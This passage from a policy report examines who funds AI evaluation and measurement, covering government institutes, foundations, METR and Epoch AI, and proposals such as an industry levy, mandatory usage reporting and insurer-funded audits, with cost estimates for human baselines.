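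The American equivalent is much smaller. NIST received $55 million in 2026 for AI research and measurement science, including $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress. The centre, now called CAISSI, evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its job also includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

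The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting part of a federal technology loan. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the $10 million from Congress would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

IFP thinks the centre needs $26 million a year for a basic version of its work and $84 million for everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. The larger budget includes $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards. Some of it would also go towards incident records, because the centre would help set up a system for banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-enabled attacks.

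The estimate may be too low, because IFP assumes that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the best models could do almost all of METR's enlarged set of tasks within months of the set's release.

The administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall by about 14 percent. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill passes, Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

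A larger budget may not give the public more information. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some people hope this arrangement will bring the centre more money, while others fear it will soften findings that the AI industry dislikes. Hospitals and state regulators can't use the centre's results if it keeps them within the government.

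The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). It expects to offer about 40 more contract posts in 2027, subject to budget negotiations (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). The office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so its staff costs can't be treated as a measurement budget.

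A better guide is its €9.08 million tender for technical help, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes. Five of the tender's six lots each cover a type of risk, including cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A group led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading AI models.

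One member of that group, SecureBio (2026), already had a contract with the American centre for biological evaluations. Sharing an evaluator may save both governments money and make their results easier to compare. But if SecureBio misjudges how hard a laboratory task is for a beginner, both governments' results could contain the same error, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

### Foundations and industry

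Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, spends far more on AI safety than any of these institutes. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* projects more than $1 billion for 2026, and the total for August alone was $352 million. It is unclear how much of this money pays for measurement, because fieldbuilding includes work like training new researchers, and much of the technical work is meant to make AI systems safer, not to measure them.

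Koivula and Tlaie proposed that AI companies pool money for independent assessments, calling philanthropic support for them "unpredictable and insufficient." Coefficient's growth makes "insufficient" less convincing than it was in 2025. But a budget that triples in a year is hardly predictable, and an evaluator that hires staff during that growth could struggle if the donor's priorities change.

Other foundations support many of the same organisations. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. The last two also support METR and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI development. Smaller donors may not be able to pay for a human baseline. One fund in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives grants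 of $5,000 to $200,000, which is less than the $240,000 needed for the cheaper design, a trial of 20 week-long tasks.

AI companies also give money collectively. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, launched its AI Safety Fund in 2023 with an initial sum of more than $10 million from companies and philanthropists for outside research, including new evaluations. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services help fund the Alignment Project, through which UK AISI and its partners have provided £27 million for research. The project's first 60 grants support work on making AI follow people's intentions, so they should not be counted as money for baselines.

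| Funder | Latest public figure | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million for 2026/27 | Capability tests and safety research; some support for METR, which collects human baselines |
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million for 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | Capability and security tests |
| EU AI Office | €9.08 million tender | Capability tests and models of risk |
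| Coefficient Giving | More than $1 billion expected in 2026, for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Safety research and training; capability tests and industry data through Epoch AI; a $100,000 grant for incident records |
| Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other foundations | No combined figure | Safety research and capability tests; support for METR |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million at its launch in 2023 | Safety research and capability tests |
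| AI companies | No regular figure for spending on measurement | Most capability tests in system cards; counts of how people use their own products |

Illinois law has created another source of money. SB 315, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. This gives auditors a steady income, but the developer still chooses and pays them. An audit can check whether a company follows its published safety policy, but it will probably not produce a human baseline or a count of uses unless the company promised one in that policy.

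### The finances of METR, Epoch AI and the incident databases

Donations provide most of METR's income. METR names more than a dozen sources, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the British institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that METR's share was for testing whether AI systems can act on their own, while the research institute RAND used its share to study misuse. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office.

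METR accepts no money from AI companies and has tightened its rule on donations from their employees. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in an online post, *Quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The stricter rule probably costs METR a lot of money, since many people who are both rich and worried about AI work at these companies.

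METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations and for its own research and engineering, but it does not give their value. Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026, which gives a very rough idea of how much an evaluator might have to raise without free tokens. The grant would buy 60 billion tokens at an assumed price of $10 per million. A donor could pay for an evaluator's use of public models but could not buy access to models that their developers have not released.

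Epoch AI discloses more about its donors' gifts than METR does. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives dates and, with one exception, amounts for donations of at least $70,000. The disclosed amounts total about $50.1 million since 2022, of which $47.8 million, or 96 percent, came from Coefficient Giving. The largest single gift, $22.7 million, arrived in October 2026. The list names eight other donors, so a count of donors would overstate how diversified this funding is.

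Unlike METR, Epoch AI takes paid work from AI companies. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that developers use to compare their models. In 2026 it also audited FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. Epoch AI lists these projects without the amounts and may omit any under $30,000, so readers can't work out how much of its income comes from the companies it measures.

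Epoch AI asks for full editorial independence over work it can publish and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that its work will matter most if AI grows quickly, which is also when the shares should do well. This is sensible financial planning, but it gives an organisation that reports on AI progress a stake in how investors see that progress.

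The OECD's incident monitor has government backing, but the AI Incident Database depends on donors and in-kind help. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, recommended the $100,000 grant for the database's upkeep. In March 2026 Coefficient gave Epoch AI $2.74 million, 27 times as much, for a public tracker of data centres, which were already among the best-measured parts of the AI industry. The tracker may still be worth the money, but the two grants suggest that a donor willing to pay for public data won't necessarily fund the data policymakers lack most.

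### Judging who can evaluate independently

Independence requires more than refusing company money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators use their own judgement about methods and results, and report both without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat their tests and to keep working over time. An organisation that is free to publish whatever it finds but has enough computing for only one test would fail this standard.

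The framework, called PAAI, has four parts:

- Power covers who decides what to test and how, and who controls the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs.
- Access covers the terms on which evaluators get those resources, such as time limits, restrictions on publication and whether the supplier can withdraw them.
- Adequacy is whether the resources allow a rigorous test, and whether the test suits the place where people will use the AI system.
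- Independence is whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish their findings and continue without anyone else's approval.

Adan and colleagues applied this to twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. In one of the joint tests, in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the test, and there is no record of Kenya running any models. The Kenyan researchers were named as co-authors, but that doesn't show they could have repeated the test themselves.

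Among the African projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the resources for it had partial independence at most. The sample is small, and because it comes from public documents, a team that ran models without recording it would look more dependent than it was. Still, the finding is a warning to funders who pay outside experts to write questions but have a developer or a richer institute run the test.

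Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a company as only partly so, because the company can take them back. This fits METR well, since its donations make it more independent while its free tokens make it less so. But the rule overstates Epoch AI's independence. Coefficient Giving may be unable to cancel a grant halfway through, but it can decline to renew one, and Epoch AI's staff know that. A funder assessing an evaluator should therefore ask whether the evaluator takes money from AI companies and what would happen if its largest donor left.

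Dave and colleagues mention minimum conditions that third-party evaluators have proposed for individual evaluations. These cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should step aside because of a conflict of interest. The conditions help only if the company agrees to them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which set the terms and may demand results very quickly. An evaluator with plenty of donors can turn down a bad deal, but then it may not get to test the model.

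*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* addresses the earlier choice of whether a government, its contractors, grant-funded researchers or the AI company itself should develop a test. It proposes nine criteria, applied in two steps, to find test developers who are both capable and suitable. A company may know better than anyone how to test its own model but still be unsuitable because it gains from a good result.

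### Compared with the industry and a statistical agency

The British institute's budget, the American centre's $10 million, the whole EU tender and the $26.7 million in donations that Epoch AI lists for 2026 add up to a little under $130 million. This is a minimum for public and charitable spending on AI measurement, and it equals about two cents for every $100 of the $581.7 billion that companies worldwide invested in AI in 2025. Adding all of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit raises the figure to about 19 cents, though most of that money may have nothing to do with measurement.

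The first total leaves out METR, whose donation amounts are not public, and everything AI companies spend on testing their own models. It also includes some work that is not measurement, such as the British institute's research on safeguards. So the true figure could be several times higher or somewhat lower.

Measurement spending needn't grow in proportion to the AI industry, since timing virologists on a test costs the same whether the industry invests $100 billion or $1 trillion. A small percentage therefore doesn't show that too little is spent. But cost alone can't explain why companies haven't paid for more baselines. The 100 week-long tasks would cost $1.2 million to $3.6 million, less than a thousandth of 1 percent of a year's corporate investment.

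The US Census Bureau has a budget of $1.5 billion for 2026. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* reports that the House's spending plan would keep it there in 2027, $521 million below the administration's request. The $130 million is less than a tenth of the Bureau's budget, but the Bureau counts the whole population and surveys most of the economy, and its AI questions are a few lines on an existing form. The comparison mostly shows what it costs to run a permanent system with interviewers, a register of businesses and staff to protect confidential answers. AI evaluators could use some of that system without paying to build another one.

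### Baselines with no regular funder

Taxpayers regularly fund the Census Bureau's survey, which measures the share of American businesses that use AI. Several funders regularly pay for capability tests of leading models. Most other baseline measurements have irregular funding or no visible funding.

METR's donors pay to time people doing tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. None of the funders in the table has announced a standing programme to measure how well benefits officers, translators or accountants do the tasks that AI is taking over. Surveys of the tasks for which workers use AI depend on grants. AI companies count the uses of their own products, but nobody regularly pays to combine those counts into a total that could serve as a denominator, or to find out what share of AI harms gets reported.

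Some of these gaps have been confirmed by people in a position to know. NHTSA doesn't collect the mileage of driverless cars, and McGregor has described the AI Incident Database's tight budget. For others, the only evidence is that nothing has been published. An AI company may have paid a hundred accountants to take a test and kept their scores private. CAISI may be evaluating as many models as before. One donor may provide half of METR's money, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects its confidentiality policy covers. Reuel and colleagues had the same difficulty with social impacts, because only developers know some of the facts.

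A grant to fill a documented gap will add something new. If nobody has said whether a figure exists, it is worth first asking the companies and institutes whether they have it and would release it. If a company has the accountants' scores, persuading it to publish them would be much cheaper than testing another hundred accountants. If it won't answer, the funder may still have to pay for the test, but everyone could then check the results.

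Europe may soon have a regular source of figures on how people use AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes a planned AI Observatory that will track trends and assess AI's impact in particular sectors. To calculate incident rates, the observatory would need usage counts from AI companies and money for its own staff.

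## Ways of paying compared

The planned European observatory will need a budget and companies' usage counts, and few funders can provide both. A foundation can pay for a survey within weeks but can't make companies open their records. A parliament can pass a law requiring them to, but this may take years.

### Six questions about a funder

Most of the differences between ways of paying come out in the answers to six questions:

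- Does the payer gain from a particular result? A company that sells an AI accountant would like human accountants to score badly.
- Is the money steady? If a survey loses its funding for a year, nobody can go back and collect that year's answers.
- Can the money move as fast as AI does?
- Can the payer compel anyone to hand over data?
- Does the money reach the right experts? Some measurements need virologists or senior programmers, who are expensive and busy.
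- Who bears the cost? A business that fills in a form pays in staff time, even if taxpayers fund the survey.

| Way of paying | Gains from a particular result? | Steady? | Fast? | Can compel data? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, through a statistical agency | Sometimes, if ministers want good news | Fairly | No | Yes, where the law allows | Taxpayers and respondents |
| An independent data centre | Depends on its funders | Until grants end | Yes | No | Taxpayers and donors |
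| A voluntary company fund | Yes | No | Yes | No | AI companies |
| A compulsory levy on companies | Yes, but they don't choose the assessor | Mostly | Once a law passes | Only if the law adds this | AI companies and their customers |
| Compulsory reporting | Yes, the company that reports | Yes | Once a law passes | Yes | The reporting companies |
| Philanthropy | Seldom financially | No | Yes | Only from grantees | Donors |
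| Insurers | They want accurate forecasts of claims | While they sell cover | Fairly | Only from customers | Policyholders |
| An international consortium | Yes, if developers are members | Depends on members | No | Only from members | Members |

Access to experts depends more on how freely the organisation doing the work can spend its money than on where the money comes from. A government body with a cap on salaries may be unable to hire a senior machine-learning researcher, but it can give a grant to a university or nonprofit that can hire one.

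### Taxes, inside government and outside it

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) is an early argument for using public money to measure AI continuously, instead of calling in experts after each surprise. Officials would choose what to measure and would keep the main datasets, while universities and companies would do some of the work under contract. The programme would start with small pilots, such as counting the AI systems in use in each sector.

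They predicted that without such a programme, companies would probably pay for measurements that served their commercial interests. This was partly right. Developers now run most of the tests in their own system cards, but foundations also pay for a lot of outside work.

Whittlestone and Clark propose that governments study AI products using only information an ordinary customer could get. This is enough for testing a product. In 2019, for example, NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. But customers can't see how often other people use a product, so the programme would not produce the denominator that a baseline needs. Whittlestone and Clark also recognised that a government might set up a measurement body whose results never reach the officials who make decisions. To guard against this, they would start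 each pilot from a particular department's existing policy need.

An agency and a foundation could jointly fund the independent centre outside government that Lane proposes, as happened with the Urban Institute and MDRC, two established research organisations. The centre would analyse job advertisements and CVs, agree common data standards with the organisations that hold the data, and run fellowships and competitions to bring in outside researchers. Government agencies could later adopt the methods that worked.

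In arguing for the centre, Lane fairly criticises a question in a 52-page Census Bureau survey that relies on an administrator to judge how AI has affected the skills of perhaps a thousand colleagues. Lane also treats the low rates of AI use in official surveys, then under 5 percent, as a sign that the system doesn't work. But the Bureau later raised the measured rate in its fortnightly survey by several points, mainly by changing the wording, which didn't require a new institution. Lane expects the centre to cost much less than the existing system but gives no budget.

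### A fund that chooses the assessors

An AI company that picks and pays its own assessor can hire a different one after a bad report. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of mortgages, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to prevent this. Leading AI companies would pay in according to how much they invest in general-purpose AI, and an independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors. An assessor would have to stop assessing the same company after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the AI Safety Fund, could provide the first money.

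This scheme is voluntary, so companies can benefit without paying, and the company that expects the worst assessment has the most reason to stay out. Even a generous voluntary arrangement leaves the company with some power over the body it funds. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts Meta has removed or left up, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

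In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues propose a levy, a compulsory charge on an industry whose proceeds are reserved for a stated purpose. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a test plan. A committee on which companies had no vote would choose among the qualified bidders, and not on price alone. The fund would pay evaluators as they completed each stage, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents.

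Their closest precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The law requires those companies to pay its fees. But these companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the precedent is better evidence for a compulsory charge than for letting a fund choose the assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that there is little empirical evidence on how well alternatives to company-paid audits work. Kalkar and all three co-authors also belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, whose field would gain from the money.

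A levy needs a law, and recent laws don't impose one. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets evaluators apply for official designation but doesn't require any company to use a designated evaluator.

### What 0.05 percent would raise now

Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they put leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each, so each would have contributed about $10 million to $50 million. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) lists much higher company forecasts for 2026.

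| Company | Capital spending forecast for 2026 | 0.05 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $97.5–102.5 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $67.5–72.5 million |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $360–370 million |

The total is nearly three times the roughly $130 million of identifiable public and charitable spending. It is also too high, because the forecasts cover all capital spending. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and much of the rest probably went on things like warehouses. If half of the four companies' spending counted as general-purpose AI, the fund would get $180 million to $185 million a year.

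The formula would also miss some of the most important developers. A company that rents its computing power from Amazon or Google records most of that cost as an operating expense, so it could train a leading model and owe almost nothing. A fairer charge would cover all spending on computing power for AI development, whether rented or owned, but the law would have to avoid charging both the cloud provider and its customer for the same machines.

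Timing people on 100 week-long tasks would cost $1.2 million to $3.6 million, so $360 million would pay for 100 to 300 such sets. This excludes the cost of writing the tasks. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), Rein, who works at METR, called writing the tasks the most expensive and difficult part. He thought the human times for METR's main set of tasks had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly a few hundred thousand. If writing the tasks and managing the contractors tripled the cost of each week-long set, $360 million would still pay for 33 to 100 sets.

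However, the fund would not keep up with the cost of measuring AI for long. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would raise the fund to $500 million. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $940 million in 2029. But if time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a set of tasks that costs $1.2 million in 2026 will have a comparable set in 2029 that costs $1.2 billion. A fund can afford to measure how long people take on the longest tasks for a few years at most, and should plan what to measure after that.

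Capital spending can also fall. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. If investors lost patience and the companies halved their spending, the fund would halve too, so it would need a reserve to keep long-running measurements going.

Koivula and Tlaie designed their fund to assess AI models, so human baselines would have to compete with safety tests for money. Reserving 5 percent of $360 million a year would give human baselines $18 million, enough for five to fifteen sets of week-long tasks at the original prices. Without a reserved share, most of the money would probably go to tests of the newest models, which attract more attention.

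### Making companies report

A law can require companies to supply figures at their own expense. IIHS wants this for the mileage of driverless cars, Casper and colleagues want it for the uses and effects of AI models, and the PREPARE Act would require it for layoffs in which AI was a factor.

Suppose twenty AI providers each need two employees, at $300,000 a year including overheads, to prepare quarterly counts of use. The industry would pay $12 million a year, which AI companies could easily afford, and the government would pay only for staff to check and publish the figures. It makes sense to require the counts from providers rather than from every business that uses AI, because those businesses include cafés and dentists who don't keep such records.

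The obvious weakness is that companies would be measuring themselves. Self-assessment is already normal in AI regulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions on evaluating and verifying AI. Ninety involve self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering both. Where these jurisdictions provide for independent checks, they have mostly borrowed them from financial supervision and data protection.

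A reporting law can also lock in a definition too early. A rule written in 2023 might have required companies to report the number of chatbot messages, which would measure little of what an AI agent does when it works for hours after a single instruction. The law should therefore let an agency update the definitions, and should require companies to report under both the old and new ones for a few months after each change.

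### Donors, insurers and a consortium

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) points out that funders can act before legislators do. It recommends that anyone who pays for an AI system make independent evaluation a condition of the money, include it in the system's budget, and secure publication rights before there are any findings to suppress.

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million for AI tutors in schools. It could set aside $500,000 for outside evaluators and require monthly usage counts from the supplier, which would probably agree to get the other $9.5 million. The foundation would then have the usage totals needed to calculate rates without a new law, but only for the systems it pays for, and not for commercial chatbots.

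Donors are also well placed to pay for the first version of a measurement, but there is a risk that nobody will take it over. Before making the first grant, a donor could ask an agency what evidence would persuade it to adopt the measurement, and then collect that evidence.

Insurers have reason to want accurate information, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers could pay auditors, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest cheaper insurance for companies that pass independent assessments. Suppose a company pays $2 million a year for insurance and an assessment costs $300,000. A 20 percent discount would save $400,000, more than the cost of the assessment. A 10 percent discount would save only $200,000, and the company would need another reason to buy the assessment.

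Insurers' crash tests and the inspections that became TÜV developed in response to accidents that were frequent enough to price. AI insurers lack the incident rates they need to set a fair discount, and one AI failure could hit many customers at once. They also care mainly about harms that lead to claims, so they have little reason to count harms for which no one is legally liable. This is why Koivula and Tlaie also call for stronger liability laws. An insurer that does collect good data may keep it private to gain an advantage over its rivals.

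*An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* proposes a body of AI developers and outside evaluators to address the small range of evaluators, poor allocation of their effort, and races to the bottom. Sharing costs makes most sense for human baselines that apply in many countries. If Britain, Canada and Japan each wanted to know how long people take to complete the same $3.6 million set of programming tasks, they could pay $1.2 million each. A survey of how British businesses use AI would be much less useful to Canada.

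Developers could bring money and model access to the consortium, but the main problem is that, as members, they would also have a say in how it tests their products. Agreement between governments would also take time. A few institutes could start by sharing the cost of a single baseline, without waiting for a treaty or a permanent organisation.

### Who should do the work

The organisation that pays doesn't have to do the measuring. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a January 2025 memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, sets out how to choose who should develop a test of an AI model.

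They first ask who has the skills, money, secret information and access to the model needed to run the test. Among those candidates, they look for whoever would work fastest and is independent enough for the risk at stake. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, it matters whether a public body could tell that the test was faulty.

They choose a government institute to test whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model. They would fund several outside groups to study whether a model helps people use already public information in a trial, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can check. They warn against relying solely on one public institute, which could lose its budget. They also suggest that governments negotiate access on evaluators' behalf.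 This would help because, as Adan and colleagues observe, developers otherwise decide who gets access and in what form.

The memo covers tests of AI models, but the same two steps work for baselines. Many organisations could time accountants at work, so a funder can choose one with no stake in the result. Only an AI company can count the uses of its own chatbot, so the conflict of interest is unavoidable and somebody else has to check the count.

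### Human trials and adoption surveys

A levy is a good way to pay for human trials. AI companies would pay it because their products create the need for the comparison, and the fund would choose a university or nonprofit evaluator to recruit people and set the conditions. The evaluator would have to publish the scores whatever they were. A company that wanted a trial under different conditions could still pay for its own, and readers could compare the two sets of results. A government institute should pay for and run trials involving dangerous biology, and may have to keep some details secret.

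Measuring most professions doesn't require tasks that last for weeks. Suppose evaluators pay 200 accountants $100 an hour to spend eight hours on a set of typical tasks. This would cost $160,000, and if half of all accountants can do a given task, the measured share would usually be within seven percentage points of the true one. Ten professions would cost $1.6 million, or perhaps twice that including the cost of preparing the tasks. This cost would not grow tenfold a year, because accountants' work changes far more slowly than what the best AI models can do.

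A levy would take years to set up, and by then there may be fewer accountants who are used to working without AI. Foundations should therefore pay for the first trials now. The trials would cost a few million dollars, a small part of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend in 2026, and the results would be useful even if a levy were never introduced.

Taxes are the best way to pay for surveys of how many businesses and workers use AI. Statistical agencies already have the register of businesses and the legal protection for answers that these surveys need, but the surveys also need decades of funding. AI companies would be poor sponsors, because high adoption figures help them attract customers and investors.

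Donors could pay for the more detailed questions about tasks at first, as they have for the Real-Time Population Survey's questions. Once the questions give sensible results, they could move to an official survey with a much larger sample. Lane's centre could try out new sources of data in the same way.

### Use counts and incident rates

Outside funding can do very little about missing use counts. Anthropic was an unusually cooperative host to METR, but it still removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A law should require the largest providers to report their uses by type of task and industry, and to pay to prepare the figures. A statistical agency should collect the figures under its confidentiality rules and publish totals. It could start with plain counts and add a combined measure, such as the Generative AI Intensity Index, if people agree on the weights.

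The agency would need a few statisticians and some computer scientists to check the reports. Taxes should pay for these staff, because an agency that depended on fees from AI companies might hesitate to challenge their figures. Foundations could help earlier by paying for the technical work on definitions.

Measuring an incident rate requires different kinds of funders, because the count of harms and the count of uses come from different sources. Studies of hospital records, insurance claims and randomly chosen wards also need funding, to estimate what share of harms people report and how many harms would have happened without AI.

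The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, is a good model for such studies. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, and both work independently of the sponsors. An AI equivalent could get its money from a levy and a government health agency, commission studies from universities, and combine their results with the statistical agency's use counts. Like NASA, which collects reports on aviation safety, it should have no power to punish those who supply information.

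Such an institute could cost, for example, $10 million a year, less than 3 percent of the $360 million the pooled fund would raise. That would pay for ten studies at $700,000 each and leave $3 million for staff and for maintaining the incident databases. But the institute could calculate rates only for uses that companies had to report, so the reporting law matters more than the institute's budget.

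### The case against new public spending

One objection to new public spending is that governments interfere with figures they dislike. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, and the American AI centre has stopped publishing its research. A levy controlled by a government board would have the same weakness. This is a strong argument against letting one agency collect all the data. If a private survey of AI use runs alongside the official one, an unexplained gap between them may reveal a problem with either. The second survey would cost extra, but a small one would be enough.

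New surveys also take up respondents' time, and people are already answering fewer of them. An agency can drop an old question for each one it adds, or ask each business only some of the questions. If the agency can get the information from provider records, it shouldn't ask businesses for it.

Public money can displace private effort, which is sometimes good. Esposito and Zhang argue that companies are each paying to check AI systems before relying on them, without sharing what they learn. Suppose fifty banks each spend $200,000, or $10 million in total, testing whether AI reads invoices as well as their clerks do. If a $2 million public baseline let them halve their spending, they would save $5 million. Displacement is a waste when the privately funded figures were already published. A government should therefore be slow to pay for another count of data centres, which Coefficient Giving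 already funds through Epoch AI.

The most serious objection is that governments may go on paying for measures that no longer work. Esposito and Zhang describe how a test wears out:

next year's validity = this year's validity × (1 − share lost) + validity added by new work

If a test loses 60 percent of its remaining validity each year and nobody adds questions, it will have 16 percent left after two years. A five-year contract to run that test would mostly buy useless scores. Kinniment and colleagues found that AI's abilities were getting harder to measure even at METR, which can change its tests much faster than a government department.

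Esposito and Zhang still want public institutes to maintain such tests, with a budget that grows as models improve. To reduce the risk of waste, a contract could end automatically once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, unless the evaluator shows that new questions would make the test useful again. Surveys of adoption, by contrast, become more useful with each year they run, so a government should fund them for at least five years at a time and keep enough money in reserve to continue them through a shutdown.
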